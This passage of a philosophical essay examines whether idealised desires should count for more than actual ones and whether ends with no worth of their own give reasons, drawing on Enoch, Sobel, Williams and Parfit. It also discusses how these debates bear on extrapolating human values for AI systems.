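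They compare the floor to Rawls's primary goods and call it "an objectivity of means, not of ends". Almost any plan goes better with accurate information and predictable rules. They also leave the measure of success to the user, so a competent AI would help Ann find better lawns. Yudkowsky's procedure already needs accuracy and competence, because the AI must get the facts right to work out what people would want if they knew more.

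Honesty is different. Suppose a patient is more likely to take her medicine if the AI exaggerates how well it works. The lie helps her recover, which is what she wants, and people might approve of such lies even after full extrapolation. Kazeev and Phan would still forbid it. If the AI has to be honest even when a lie would better serve the patient's end, honesty is not just a means to that end.

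The floor is more like Rawls's principles of justice than his list of primary goods. It is a fixed limit on what the AI may do, whatever anyone wants. It doesn't give the patient a new final end, since she may not care whether people are honest with her.

The floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness also excludes less than Kazeev and Phan hope. They report that roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and that hitting children at home is legal in over 130 jurisdictions. They want AI systems not to endorse the practice. An accurate AI would tell a father that hitting his son will damage the boy's health. But if the father cares only about obedience and the law allows hitting, the floor gives the AI no further objection. Kazeev and Phan say that other safety limits still apply to requests that are legal but harmful. Those limits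 must rest on something outside the floor, such as concern for the child.

### Helping people to flourish

A designer could add such concerns openly. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They think Yudkowsky assumes that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and they don't share that assumption. They describe four kinds of theory about what makes a life go well, based on pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, the exercise of human excellences, or a list of things that are good whether or not anyone wants them. They decline to choose between them because they think all four elements matter and affect each other.

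This works well when the elements support each other. Ben enjoys his friends, wants to see them, and becomes more patient in their company, and most lists of good things include friendship. Ann's life satisfies her desires and gives her pleasure, but it is badly lacking by the standard of a list that includes close relationships.

Laukkonen and colleagues think people should be able to choose between an AI that simply follows instructions and one that encourages their long-term development. If Ann asks for help with counting, the AI supplies means to an end she already has. If she asks it to help her become more sociable, it may give her a new final end, but she has authorised the change. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast this kind of guidance with imposing goals on people who have not consented to them.

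Designers still have some influence when users can choose. Laukkonen and colleagues also want developers to test AI systems for how well they promote flourishing, and to select training material that encourages kindness. A user who never changes the settings will get an AI with these aims, which may be excellent but come from the developers' view of a good life rather than from extrapolating the user's wishes. The proposal therefore adds ends by default, though users can reject them.

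### What "right" refers to

Yudkowsky's (2008) *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* offers an answer to anyone who takes the example of Ben, Ann and Abe to suggest that planting lawns would become right if enough people wanted to count grass. He thinks that when people call something right, they refer to a particular standard, which most humans probably share although nobody can state it in full. An agent with a different standard might use the same word, but would be talking about something else.

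He was replying to an objection from Chappell. Suppose Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If Bob means only that his own standard prohibits abortion, Sally could agree that it does, and they would not be disagreeing.

Yudkowsky replies that Bob can be mistaken about what his own standard prohibits. He compares a person's morality to a short computer program with a very long output. An idealised computer with six internal states can print more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops, so someone could know all its instructions and still be wrong about what it will print. Bob may have false beliefs about what a foetus can feel. He may also be relying, without noticing, on a religious upbringing he no longer accepts as a guide. If he and Sally have the same standard, or similar enough ones, at least one of them is wrong about what it prohibits.

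Two agents with entirely different standards have nothing to disagree about in this sense. Yudkowsky imagines one machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants pencils. They act differently, but neither is mistaken about what is right. When a reader remarked that Yudkowsky would think any other moral system best if he held it, Yudkowsky replied that he would only think it "frooter", a made-up word for whatever that system measures, and would be correct.

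He is reluctant to say this about human beings. He suggests that even psychopaths share our standard if they would take a pill to cure themselves once they were fully informed. That gives an AI some reason to extrapolate their values rather than exclude them. But we don't know how many psychopaths would take the pill, and some people who now care about others might choose a pill that stopped them caring.

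On this account, "right" works like "metre". For many years a metre was the length of a particular metal bar kept near Paris. If someone had secretly replaced the bar with a longer one, people might have called a longer distance a metre, but the Eiffel Tower would not have become shorter. Similarly, if grass-counters replaced most of humanity, they might call lawn-planting "right", but that would not make it right in Ben's sense.

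So Yudkowsky can consistently say that cruelty would still be wrong in a world of Caligulas, because he uses "wrong" to refer to a fixed human standard. Caligula can accept that his behaviour is wrong by that standard and carry on, since accepting it doesn't give him a new end. Yudkowsky's view also doesn't add fixed content to extrapolation, since the grass-counters' I(D) is the same whatever word they use for it.

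It also doesn't change what the AI would do in the second population. If the AI acts on the wishes of whoever exists when it starts, Ann and Abe outvote Ben, and it plants lawns that Ben can truthfully call a waste. A programmer who shared Ben's standard could tell the AI to keep extrapolating Ben, Grace and Hugo even after they were replaced. That would preserve friendship as an aim, but only because the programmer had chosen the people who valued it.

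### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might therefore be to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to calculate more and more digits of π.

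The example of Carol and Dan, who rank pleasure and agony in opposite ways, supports the thesis. A program that plans well for Carol has to predict which actions lead to pleasure and which lead to agony. If a programmer reverses the program's ranking of the two and leaves its predictions unchanged, it will plan equally well for Dan. There are some exceptions, such as a machine whose only goal is to become stupid, because it would soon lose its intelligence if it succeeded.

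Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, not how common each kind would be, so it is compatible with Yudkowsky's hope that most people would become kinder if they thought for longer. But it does mean that thinking faster can't guarantee kindness, because the same improvement might only make someone else better at being cruel.

An objectivist could reply that a highly intelligent agent would see that suffering is bad, just as it would see that there is no largest prime number. If suffering is bad, an agent that overlooks this is missing a truth, and calling it superintelligent seems strange.

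Bostrom can accept that suffering is objectively bad. He allows that an agent might plan superbly and still lack some of a fully rational agent's sensitivity to reasons. Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't mind pain if it comes on a future Tuesday, lacks this kind of sensitivity. The objector can define "intelligence" to include it, but a machine without it would be no less powerful. The machine could still predict exactly when people will scream and what they will call bad, and use both predictions in its plans.

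The objector may mean instead that anyone who truly believes suffering is bad will want to prevent it. This needs a further argument, since people often seem to believe that something is bad and do it anyway. Even if the argument worked, it would not show that a machine had to form the belief, because someone could build a machine that predicts and plans without any views about what is good.

If the objector is right about human beings, however, Yudkowsky's procedure should reflect that without any change. He says that if some moral argument would convince every human being who heard it with an open mind, extrapolation would lead people to its conclusion. Every extrapolated person would then oppose suffering, without anyone having to write that into the procedure.

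Chappell doubts that any such procedure could reliably do that. In a comment on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, he agrees with the objector that morality consists of standards common to all fully reasonable agents, but he points out that some people are permanently unreasonable. Bob, for example, might hold a view that conflicts with his other beliefs and never give it up, whatever facts or arguments he heard. Chappell would still say that Bob is mistaken. An AI that only predicts what Bob would think after hearing more facts and arguments will predict that he keeps his view. It could correct him by imagining a more reasonable Bob, but then its programmers would have to tell it what being reasonable requires.

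## Why ideal preferences should count for more than actual ones

Yudkowsky's AI would sometimes overrule what people want now in favour of what they would want if they were wiser. Brandt and Railton also give improved desires authority over actual ones. An objectivist can explain this easily, because she thinks better-informed people are more likely to notice what is worth wanting. A subjectivist thinks there is nothing of that kind to notice, so she needs another explanation. Enoch (2005) argues in *Why idealize?* that she doesn't have a good one.

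### A watch that can't be wrong

Enoch's main example is a watch. Its owner can make it more reliable by charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism. These improvements make sense because the time doesn't depend on what her watch shows. If it did, the watch would be right even with a flat battery, and she would have nothing to improve.

Enoch thinks the same is true of desires. In an example from Sobel, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't realise that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Subjectivists who count every actual desire have to say that the marriage would be good for her, which is hard to believe. They can avoid that verdict by counting only informed desires. But Enoch thinks they can defend this change only by treating informed desires as better evidence of what was good for the woman all along, which would mean giving up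 subjectivism.

She might answer that better verdicts are justification enough. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealised theories get the verdicts right. But many other theories could give the same verdicts, and so could a long enough list. He wants a reason to accept idealised theories that doesn't depend on their verdicts.

Sobel doubts that philosophers chose idealisation to get the results they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want. Someone who wanted a procedure to give particular answers would be unlikely to pick one whose answers are so hard to discover.

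### Lewis and our ordinary practice

David Lewis offers a different defence in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). On his account, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, and to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes wants them but doesn't value them. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. A man who wonders whether to value a solitary life by the sea should picture the long winters as well as the quiet mornings, and see whether he then wants to want that life. Lewis doesn't assume that everyone would value the same things.

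People already do something like this. When they are unsure whether a job would suit them, they try to imagine it more fully. They also trust their desires most when they know the options well, as with flavours of ice cream. Lewis can say that his theory only describes this practice more exactly.

Enoch agrees that people picture a job in detail, but he explains it differently. He thinks they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that the job already has some value and that imagination helps them detect it. So the practice fits the watch example and doesn't support the idea that their responses create the value.

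A subjectivist could agree that ordinary people think this way but propose that they keep imagining the options and drop the belief in independent value. Enoch concedes that his objection does not defeat such a revisionary theory. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, since Lewis, Brandt, Railton and Williams mostly offered their theories as revisions. But the revisionist still has to explain why she keeps the practice of imagining the options after rejecting the belief behind it.

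### What the option is really like

Sobel himself answers that information shows a person what she is responding to. He agrees with Enoch that idealisation helps people track something independent of their desires. But he thinks they track facts about what an option would be like, including how it would feel, and he doesn't count these as facts about its value.

His model is an ice cream test in which the taster cleans her palate between flavours and is equally hungry for each one. The experimenters can also run the test double-blind. They have good reason to take these precautions even though no flavour is the correct one to prefer.

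Unlike Enoch's watch, a desire has an object, and the person who has the desire doesn't decide what that object is like. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart pictures a happy marriage, but the marriage would be miserable. Sobel admits that in the ordinary sense she does want to marry him. But her desire isn't a response to the marriage as it would be, and she might say afterwards that she never really wanted that marriage. If getting what she wants is supposed to be good for her, it matters whether what she gets is what she wanted. Subjectivists therefore have a reason, from within their own theory, to require that desires be informed.

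Sobel mentions another possible reason, in the spirit of Hume. Beliefs can be true or false but desires can't, so a person who forms her desires in light of all the facts has let reason influence them as far as it can. He sets this reason aside because it would require too much. Someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla, for example, doesn't need to know how far away Saturn is. Williams asks only that a person have no false beliefs, and Lewis asks for accurate imagination.

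Sobel's answer works better for the marriage than for the pineapple he has never tasted. The woman has a desire that misrepresents its object, but he has no desire for pineapple, so there is no inaccurate desire to correct. To conclude that pineapple would be good for him, Sobel must also claim that a desire he would form on tasting it already counts. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that he wants to eat things he enjoys and pineapple is a means to this.

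### Which corrections accuracy supports

Idealisations usually do more than add facts. The woman with circular preferences about tea, coffee and water may know exactly what each drink is like, so accuracy gives her no reason to change any of these preferences. A subjectivist might say she has to break the circle because otherwise there is no drink she most wants. But subjectivism could equally well imply that no drink is best for her.

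Sobel's rationale is also a poor fit for desires with bad origins. The man who went hungry as a boy may save too much because he thinks he is closer to poverty than he is, and an accurate picture of his finances would correct that. But suppose he already sees clearly what saving and spending would be like, and would lose the desire to save only by dwelling on his childhood. He can't learn what saving is like now from facts about his childhood, so Sobel's rationale doesn't support removing the desire, though Brandt's therapy might remove it.

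Accuracy can't justify Rawls's ban on pure time preference either. The woman who steadily discounts the future may picture every year of it accurately and still prefer fewer good days soon to more good days later. Even if her preference is mistaken, she isn't wrong about what those days would be like.

Accuracy sometimes gives a reason to ignore a fact's effect on someone's desires. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that learning everything about grapes might set off a chemical process in his brain and make him crave a life of counting blades of grass on courthouse lawns. In his 2007 paper, Sobel replies that a subjectivist can restrict authority to desires that come from appreciating their objects. Facts about grapes don't help anyone appreciate counting grass. Sobel admits that no philosopher has a worked-out account of which facts are relevant to which desires, but his rationale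 at least gives some guidance on where to look for one.

Some bad choices don't come from preferences that need correcting. A smoker who wants above all to stop but lights a cigarette anyway has chosen badly. Her weakness doesn't change what she wants most, so Sobel thinks a subjectivist can still say that she has most reason to stop.

An idealisation may also be unable to give an accurate picture of the options, as Sobel argued about lives that nobody could compare from the inside. He accepts that it loses this rationale to the extent that it can't.

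So a theorist who wants ideal preferences to be fully informed, coherent and healthy in origin needs more than one argument. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has complained that both critics and defenders overlook how different the roles of idealisation can be in a subjectivist theory. Sobel has a good argument for one of these roles.

### Williams's internal reasons

Williams also limits what idealisation may add. He begins with a person's "subjective motivational set", which includes her desires, loyalties, projects and emotional dispositions. She has an internal reason to do something if deliberating soundly from this set, without false beliefs, could motivate her to do it.

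Sound deliberation involves more than finding means to an end. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may have to work out what would count as one. She may be able to do two things she wants by doing one on Saturday and the other on Sunday. She may also imagine an outcome in detail and find that she no longer wants it. But Williams doesn't require her to have any particular end, so if she doesn't already care about morality or her own future, sound deliberation doesn't have to make her care.

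Williams defends this limit with the example of Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insist that he has reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and we can suppose that joining would serve nothing he cares about. Williams thinks a reason must be able to explain what someone does when he acts on it. Family tradition could explain Owen's joining only if it came to motivate him.

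Someone might say that Owen would be motivated to enlist if he came to believe he had a reason to. Williams asks how correct deliberation could lead him to believe this. If Owen started from something he already cared about, the reason would be internal. If he didn't, Williams can't see how deliberation could produce a new motive. Owen's family might frighten or charm him into enlisting, but that would not show he had overlooked a reason. An objectivist will answer that recognising a good reason is itself correct deliberation, even if it starts from no existing desire, so Williams's argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who already thinks people can recognise such reasons.

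According to Sobel, Williams corrects people's beliefs but not their ends because he thinks every rational deliberator has a general interest in being factually informed. He doesn't think everyone has a similar interest in being moral. The correction of beliefs therefore comes from the agent's own concerns.

Williams's argument needs only the claim that people want facts that help them get what they care about. The gin drinker wants to know what is in her glass because she wants gin. Information is then a useful means, like Ann's and Ben's money. The stronger claim that everybody wants knowledge for its own sake would give everybody a final end, but a woman with a family history of an incurable disease may prefer not to take a reliable test for it.

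Williams's other requirement, sound deliberation, is less definite. In the 2007 paper, Sobel notes that Williams lists several kinds of good deliberation but doesn't explain how to tell good examples of each from bad ones. Many failures of deliberation may be failures to appreciate the facts. Someone who doesn't properly imagine a solitary winter by the sea, for example, has an inaccurate idea of living there. In such cases, requiring sound deliberation would add little to requiring accuracy.

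### Whether actual desires come first

Enoch assumes that a subjectivist naturally starts with actual desires and needs a special reason to prefer ideal ones. He supports this by appealing to the aims of Williams and Railton, which he thinks favour actual desires. Williams wants reasons to be able to explain what people do, and actual people are the ones who act. Railton wants a person's good to suit her, so that she doesn't find it alien. Enoch allows that if subjectivists didn't start out preferring actual desires, the better verdicts of ideal desires would be reason enough to choose them.

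Sobel replies that Williams asks only that a reason be capable of motivating someone. Williams wanted to allow that people can fail to be moved by reasons they have, which would be impossible if a reason had to motivate the actual agent.

Railton's aim gives no reason to favour actual desires either. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it has no reason to find it alien when she learns this. Parents tell children to try a food because they might like it. Visitors ask local people where to eat, and it would be very odd for them to refuse to ask on the grounds that the answer might give them unfamiliar desires.

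Actual desires can feel alien. A smoker who hates his craving for cigarettes still has it, and Enoch's default would count it. Enoch could try to exclude it by counting only what people actually want for its own sake, as the philosopher Donald Hubin does. But Enoch asks Hubin why only some actual desires should count, so his own default seems to include all of them. Sobel concludes that this default can't keep people from being alienated from their own good, which was its one attraction.

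This reply is convincing. It removes the special claim of actual desires, which is enough by Enoch's own account, though it doesn't show that ideal desires are the default. But in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his answer to Sobel, Enoch again objects that most of these theorists let only some of our responses count.

### Reasons and colours

In *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, the philosopher Marko Jurjako holds roughly that a fact is a reason for someone to act if she would be disposed to act on it when rational. He defended idealisation in a 2026 exchange about the book, answering Enoch by comparing reasons with colours (*Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, 2026).

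Suppose grass is green because ordinary people judge it green in normal light. Its colour then depends on human responses, but someone who looks at it under a red lamp can still be wrong. A theorist can therefore insist on good light without treating colours as independent of the people who see them. Jurjako thinks idealisation similarly allows people to be mistaken about their reasons.

The comparison shows that a subjectivist can idealise consistently, but not why she should choose one set of conditions over another. A theory that counted only the desires people have before breakfast would also imply that their desires at lunch could be mistaken. Jurjako needs something like Sobel's argument to explain why being informed matters and the time of day doesn't.

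Another critic, Attila Tanyi, thinks that people can change their view of colour without losing much, but that reasons that depended on human responses might have no authority left. Jurjako replies that he keeps a thin standard of rationality, close to taking effective means, and doesn't try to reduce it to facts that involve no norms. He also doubts that ordinary people are objectivists, as Enoch claims, because surveys of their moral views don't clearly support this. Yifan Sun answers that the surveys are neutral, but Jurjako says that neutrality is enough for him because Enoch's explanation of our practice requires people to be objectivists.

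### Reitsma's simpler subjectivism

Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, accepts much of Jurjako's subjectivism but thinks it doesn't need idealisation. He separates what a person would be best advised to do from how well she has deliberated. For example, a traveller in a hurry takes the shortest road, with no way of knowing that it is flooded. He has deliberated faultlessly, but he would have been best advised to take the longer road, which would have got him there sooner.

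The drinker with the glass of petrol, whom Reitsma calls Sippy, has also deliberated well but should not drink it. His actual desire for gin and the fact that the glass contains petrol are enough to explain why, without appealing to what he would want if he were better informed.

That appeal could even mislead. Reitsma imagines that idealisation makes Sippy dwell on the slight chance that a waiter is dishonest, which frightens him so much that he never wants to order a drink in a bar again. The real Sippy has had no such fright and still has reason to find some gin. In another of Reitsma's cases, a man who has always helped outsiders temporarily loses the will to do so. Vivid information about their suffering might revive his concern, or it might convince him that the problem is too big for him to help.

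Jurjako answers part of this worry by treating the ideal self as an adviser, as Railton does. In a case from Smith, a man loses badly at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. His ideal self would calmly shake the opponent's hand. If the real man tried that, he might lose control, so his ideal self would advise him to leave the court politely. A frightened ideal Sippy could likewise advise the real one to have his gin, if he could set his own fear aside. Railton admitted that an adviser might be unable to do this.

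The two kinds of subjectivism agree about the petrol case, but they can disagree when information would change a final end. Suppose a man wants revenge for its own sake but would stop wanting it if he pictured it accurately. On Reitsma's view, his desire gives him at least some reason to take revenge, unless something else he wants undermines it. An idealised account can deny that he has any reason to take revenge. Sobel's argument supports the idealised account if the man's desire depends on a false picture of what revenge would be like.

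Reitsma could reply that the man really wants satisfaction, and that revenge is a bad means to it. The natural test is whether he would still want revenge if it brought him no satisfaction. But that test already depends on what he would want in other circumstances. In the 2007 paper, Sobel suspects that the answers to such questions partly determine what anyone actually wants for its own sake. If he is right, the simpler view can't avoid hypothetical desires entirely.

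### What the realist still wants explained

Reitsma also thinks Jurjako has not answered the realist, who believes that some things are valuable independently of anyone's desires. Jurjako tries to explain why this belief is so natural. On his account, evolution has disposed animals to see things directly as food to eat or danger to avoid, and humans similarly see some acts as things not to do. For example, many people still feel strongly that incest is wrong after they have run out of arguments.

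Reitsma doubts that this explains every belief about value. Thomas Nagel believes that an innocent child's flourishing is valuable in itself, and he may have kept that belief after long and careful reflection, unlike someone who can't defend a feeling about incest. Reitsma suggests that religious teaching about human dignity might explain the content of Nagel's belief more directly. He adds that explaining where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false.

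This challenge applies to Reitsma's simpler subjectivism as much as to Jurjako's. A theorist can explain what Sippy has reason to drink without showing that a child's flourishing matters only because someone cares about it.

### Accuracy and common ends

If Sobel is right, a subjectivist can prefer informed desires without supposing that they lead to any particular end. Gibbard's Caligula wants his victims to feel exactly as they do, so his desire is for its object as it really is, and Sobel's standard of accuracy gives no reason to discount it. A kind emperor could picture the same suffering just as accurately and want to prevent it.

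The person herself need not even want accuracy. The woman who refuses the medical test has a fully informed adviser, who knows the result and how she would take it, and he might want her never to find out. He must see her choices accurately, but he need not make knowing the truth one of her ends.

On Enoch's watch analogy, idealisation could give preferences fixed content if objectivism were true and better conditions led everyone to want what is worth wanting. The rationale available to a subjectivist adds only a standard of accuracy.

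## Whether ends with no worth of their own can give reasons

Even when someone knows exactly what an option would be like and wants it, an objectivist will still ask whether it is worth having. If counting blades of grass is worthless, then setting out early to find the best lawn is worthless too, even though it is a sensible way to count more of them. The objectivist claims that skill in choosing means can't give anyone a reason to pursue a worthless end, so if no end is worth pursuing, nobody has a reason to pursue one intelligently.

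In everyday cases the two sides mostly recommend the same actions. Parfit explains that people usually want things that are in some way worth achieving. He adds that having a desire can make other facts true that give reasons, such as that satisfying the desire may be pleasant, or that leaving it unsatisfied may be distressing or distracting. So he can agree that Rawls's grass-counter has a reason to count, because the man enjoys it. The two sides disagree about a case in which Ann gets no pleasure from counting, doesn't mind when she has to stop, and wants to count anyway. Many subjectivists would say she still has a reason to count, while Parfit would say she has none.

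They can also disagree about the strength of a reason. Suppose a man wants to look at new cars on Saturday more than he wants to visit his sick father. On most desire-based theories, he has more reason to go to the showroom. Parfit thinks it depends on which is more worth doing.

### Where a chain of desires begins

Ann wants coins so that she can take the bus to the park and count the grass there. Each of her desires depends on another, except the desire to count grass. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argues that every chain of desire-based reasons begins with a desire like this, which the person has no desire-based reason to have. He thinks such a desire can't give anyone reasons for anything else, and concludes that subjective theories are "built on sand".

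Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, replies to a draft of the book and points out that Parfit can't assume that a state of mind gives reasons only if the person has a reason to be in it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, says that he loves cold showers, that other people hate them, and that neither attitude is irrational. He thinks people have no reasons to like or dislike such sensations, yet he accepts that liking cold showers gives him a reason to take them. So Parfit needs another ground for saying that likings can give reasons and desires can't.

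### The Agony Argument

Parfit's main argument concerns future pain. Suppose a man can take a tablet today and prevent a day of agony next month. He knows what the agony will be like and has thought about it carefully, but he doesn't care now what he will feel then, and nothing else he wants depends on it. The argument runs:

1. A person could deliberate ideally and still have no present desire that avoiding future agony would serve.
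2. If subjectivism is true, this person has no reason to avoid the agony.
3. He does have a reason to avoid it.
4. So subjectivism is false.

Critics of subjectivism have more often objected that it gives some people no reason to be moral. Many subjectivists accept that result, but it is much harder to accept that someone might have no reason to avoid agony.

One might object to the first premise on the grounds that a sensation isn't agony unless the person strongly wants it to stop. Parfit agrees that the man will have this desire next month, but says he may not have it today. Sobel thinks a vivid and accurate impression of the pain would make most people care about it in advance. But he grants that it might not move everyone, and a theory of reasons has to cover agents whose psychology is very different from ours.

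In another argument about present pain, Parfit says agony is bad because the person dislikes the sensation, and that disliking is different from desiring. People can desire future events, but they can dislike only sensations they are having now. Sobel answers that this shows only that dislikes differ from some desires. A dislike could still be a kind of desire about a present sensation. It would then be unusually well informed, because the person is having the sensation. That would explain why subjectivists who give authority to accurately informed desires should give great authority to the desire to end present agony.

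To explain the man's reason to take the tablet today, Sobel proposes a Reasons Transfer Principle, according to which someone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring that about. The man will have a reason to escape his agony next month, because he will desperately want to, so he has a reason to take the tablet now. If Sobel is right, the second premise is false.

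Parfit anticipated an appeal to future desires. He says the theories he criticises count only the desires a person has now, or would have now after deliberating, and that their other assumptions prevent them from counting future ones. A theory that counted a person's desires at all times would be very different.

Sobel replies that Parfit stipulates this without arguing for it. He suspects that Parfit is thinking of Williams, who held that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. A desire the man will have next month can't explain what he does today. But Sobel thinks the best subjectivist theories have already dropped this requirement, because they appeal to an ideal adviser whose wishes for a person may move neither the adviser nor that person to act. He adds that if Parfit is right about the label, subjectivists should concede it. They could still say that all reasons ultimately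 come from desires nobody has a reason to have, and the Agony Argument would not count against that view.

This reply seems right about the argument as Parfit states it. But the Transfer Principle has its own difficulties. If the man's reasons can come from what he will want next month, it is not obvious why they can't also come from what his neighbour wants now. Thomas Nagel raised this kind of challenge in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Sobel answers that the man with the tablet is the same person as the man who will be in agony next month, but a different person from his neighbour.

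Parfit had already attacked theories that treat all times alike but not all people. He compares "I" with "now", since someone who asks what to do is asking what *I* should do *now*. If a reason can apply to one person and not to another, Parfit thinks it can also apply to that person at one time and not at another. His target was the theory that everyone has most reason to do what is best for himself over his whole life, but Sobel's principle makes the same distinction between times and people. Sobel can defend the distinction by saying that reasons belong to a person who lasts through time. That makes his position coherent, though the man who doesn't care about next month may not see why being the same person should matter so much.

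The principle also has odd results when someone's values change for the worse. Suppose a kind man knows that a brain disease will make him want to torture people. On a subjectivist view, he will then have a reason to torture them, so the principle seems to give him a reason to buy the equipment now. Sobel calls such cases difficult and sets them aside. He could restrict the principle to later desires that a person's present values don't oppose. But then a man who despised the person he was going to become might have no reason to spare that person agony, and Parfit would say that he has one. A principle that covered only agony would avoid both results, but a subjectivist would have to explain why it covers agony and not the other things people will mind.

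If the Agony Argument succeeds, I(D) can leave out something a person has reason to want. An AI that followed the man's extrapolated wishes might let him throw the tablet away, unless its designer had required some concern for future agony regardless of what the man wanted. That concern would be fixed content, and the designer would have added it because agony is worth avoiding. On Sobel's view, the procedure would instead require everyone to care now about what they will care about later. This also adds something to every I(D), but it doesn't favour one later concern over another, so Ann would have to care now about her future grass-counting and Caligula about his future cruelty.

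### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a man who cares about pleasure and pain in his future except when they will come on a Tuesday. He would choose ten hours of pain on Tuesday over one hour of equally intense pain on Monday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He knows that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Parfit says that the day is no reason to prefer the longer pain, and that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

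Sobel's principle covers this case too, because the man will want the pain to stop when Tuesday comes. Smith instead says that the man's desires would be more coherent without the arbitrary exception. *Examples of irrational desires* (2007), a blog post, similarly calls the exception ad hoc, because the man treats like cases differently. Parfit answers that subjectivists can't appeal to arbitrariness here. The exception is arbitrary because a pain's being on a Tuesday, unlike its being mild, gives no reason to care less about it, and he thinks only an objectivist can say this. The usual coherence conditions don't forbid the exception either.

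He would already violate Rawls's rule against favouring a time merely because of its position. The rule is broader than Parfit's criticism, as some of Parfit's other examples show.

| Attitude | Example | Rawls's rule | Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores future Tuesdays | Ten hours of pain on Tuesday, not one on Monday | Irrational | Irrational |
| Cares half as much about anything more than a year away | Three weeks of pain in 13 months, not two weeks in 11 months | Irrational | Irrational |
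| Cares less about pain the further away it is | A worse pain in a few weeks, not a milder one this afternoon | Irrational | Perhaps defensible |

In the second row, the man counts the three weeks as one and a half, so they seem better to him than two. Parfit objects that the man draws a sharp line where nothing changes, since a pain in 53 weeks is no different from a pain in 52. He makes the same objection to a man who gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home but won't help those a mile and a quarter away. Parfit thinks it may not be irrational to care about nobody else, but that it is irrational to care greatly about strangers within a mile and not about those just beyond it.

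Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* defends the man who ignores Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), another blog post, sets out her argument and replies to it. In Parfit's version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges ten hours of pain for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to cancel it. Street thinks this conflict makes the example hard to judge, so she imagines someone whose preferences stay the same all week.

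She calls him Indy. He becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, like a monk who can walk calmly over hot coals. He still has the sensations, but they don't trouble him, and on other days he knows that they won't trouble him on Tuesday. When we imagine his life in this much detail, he seems strange, but he doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

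The blog post objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. The post therefore gives him a different choice, in which a machine will cause him either intense suffering on Tuesday, after making him believe that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. Otherwise, according to the post, he is as irrational as Parfit's man.

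The post is right that Indy's detachment explains why he seems reasonable. But Street can accept this and still say that someone who chose Tuesday would be making no mistake. She already accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula has reason to be cruel, so she can also accept that a person may have reason to prefer suffering on Tuesdays. Her opponent has to rely on the judgement that this preference is plainly irrational. Many people share that judgement, though they have never met anyone with the preference.

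If that judgement is correct, extrapolation needs at least one ban that information and coherence don't supply. Otherwise an AI might move all of the man's painful operations to Tuesdays, because that is what his ideal self wants on the other six days. The ban would be narrow, since it would only stop people from ignoring a pain because of the day it comes.

### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, or to get rid of the silence. He sees nothing good about having the radio on. Quinn thought this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on radios, and used the example to argue against the idea that a desire is just a disposition to act.

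More information needn't change the man's disposition. He might know how radios work, what is on every station and how it will feel to turn each knob, and still reach for the next radio. His disposition is also consistent, since he treats all silent radios alike. So it could survive a demanding idealisation without giving him a reason to act on it.

On a common account, a belief tends to disappear when a person finds that the world doesn't match it, whereas a desire persists and moves her to change the world. The radio man's disposition counts as a desire on this account, because seeing a silent radio makes him turn it on. Sobel rejects the account but admits that he has no better one. He also says that subjectivists can't adopt some philosophers' view that desiring something involves seeing a reason for it. That view would distinguish desires from the man's disposition, but it would make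 desires partly judgements about reasons, and subjectivists think desires don't respond to any prior value.

Some subjectivists have other ways to separate the two. The thought of a radio playing doesn't please this man, so Fehige would not count it as dear to him. He also need not want to want the radio on, so he may not value it in Lewis's sense. In his later paper, Sobel distinguishes theories that appeal to whatever motivates people from theories that appeal to what they favour. Quinn's example is a serious problem for the first kind of theory, but not obviously for the second.

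An objectivist may reply that these subjectivists have succeeded only by bringing in something good. If turning on the radio pleases the man, his pleasure gives him the reason to do it. That is plausible if he enjoys doing it, but less clear when someone wants something he will never experience. Nagel imagined a person who, for no reason, wants there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket, simply because he likes the idea. Parfit calls this "an excellent whim" and thinks its object may be aesthetically appealing, but he considers wanting parsley in the sea a poor whim. A subjectivist can say that Nagel's person has a reason because he likes the idea, and that someone who liked the idea of parsley in the sea just as much would have an equally strong reason. An objectivist who thinks the moon makes a difference has to explain what is better about having parsley there.

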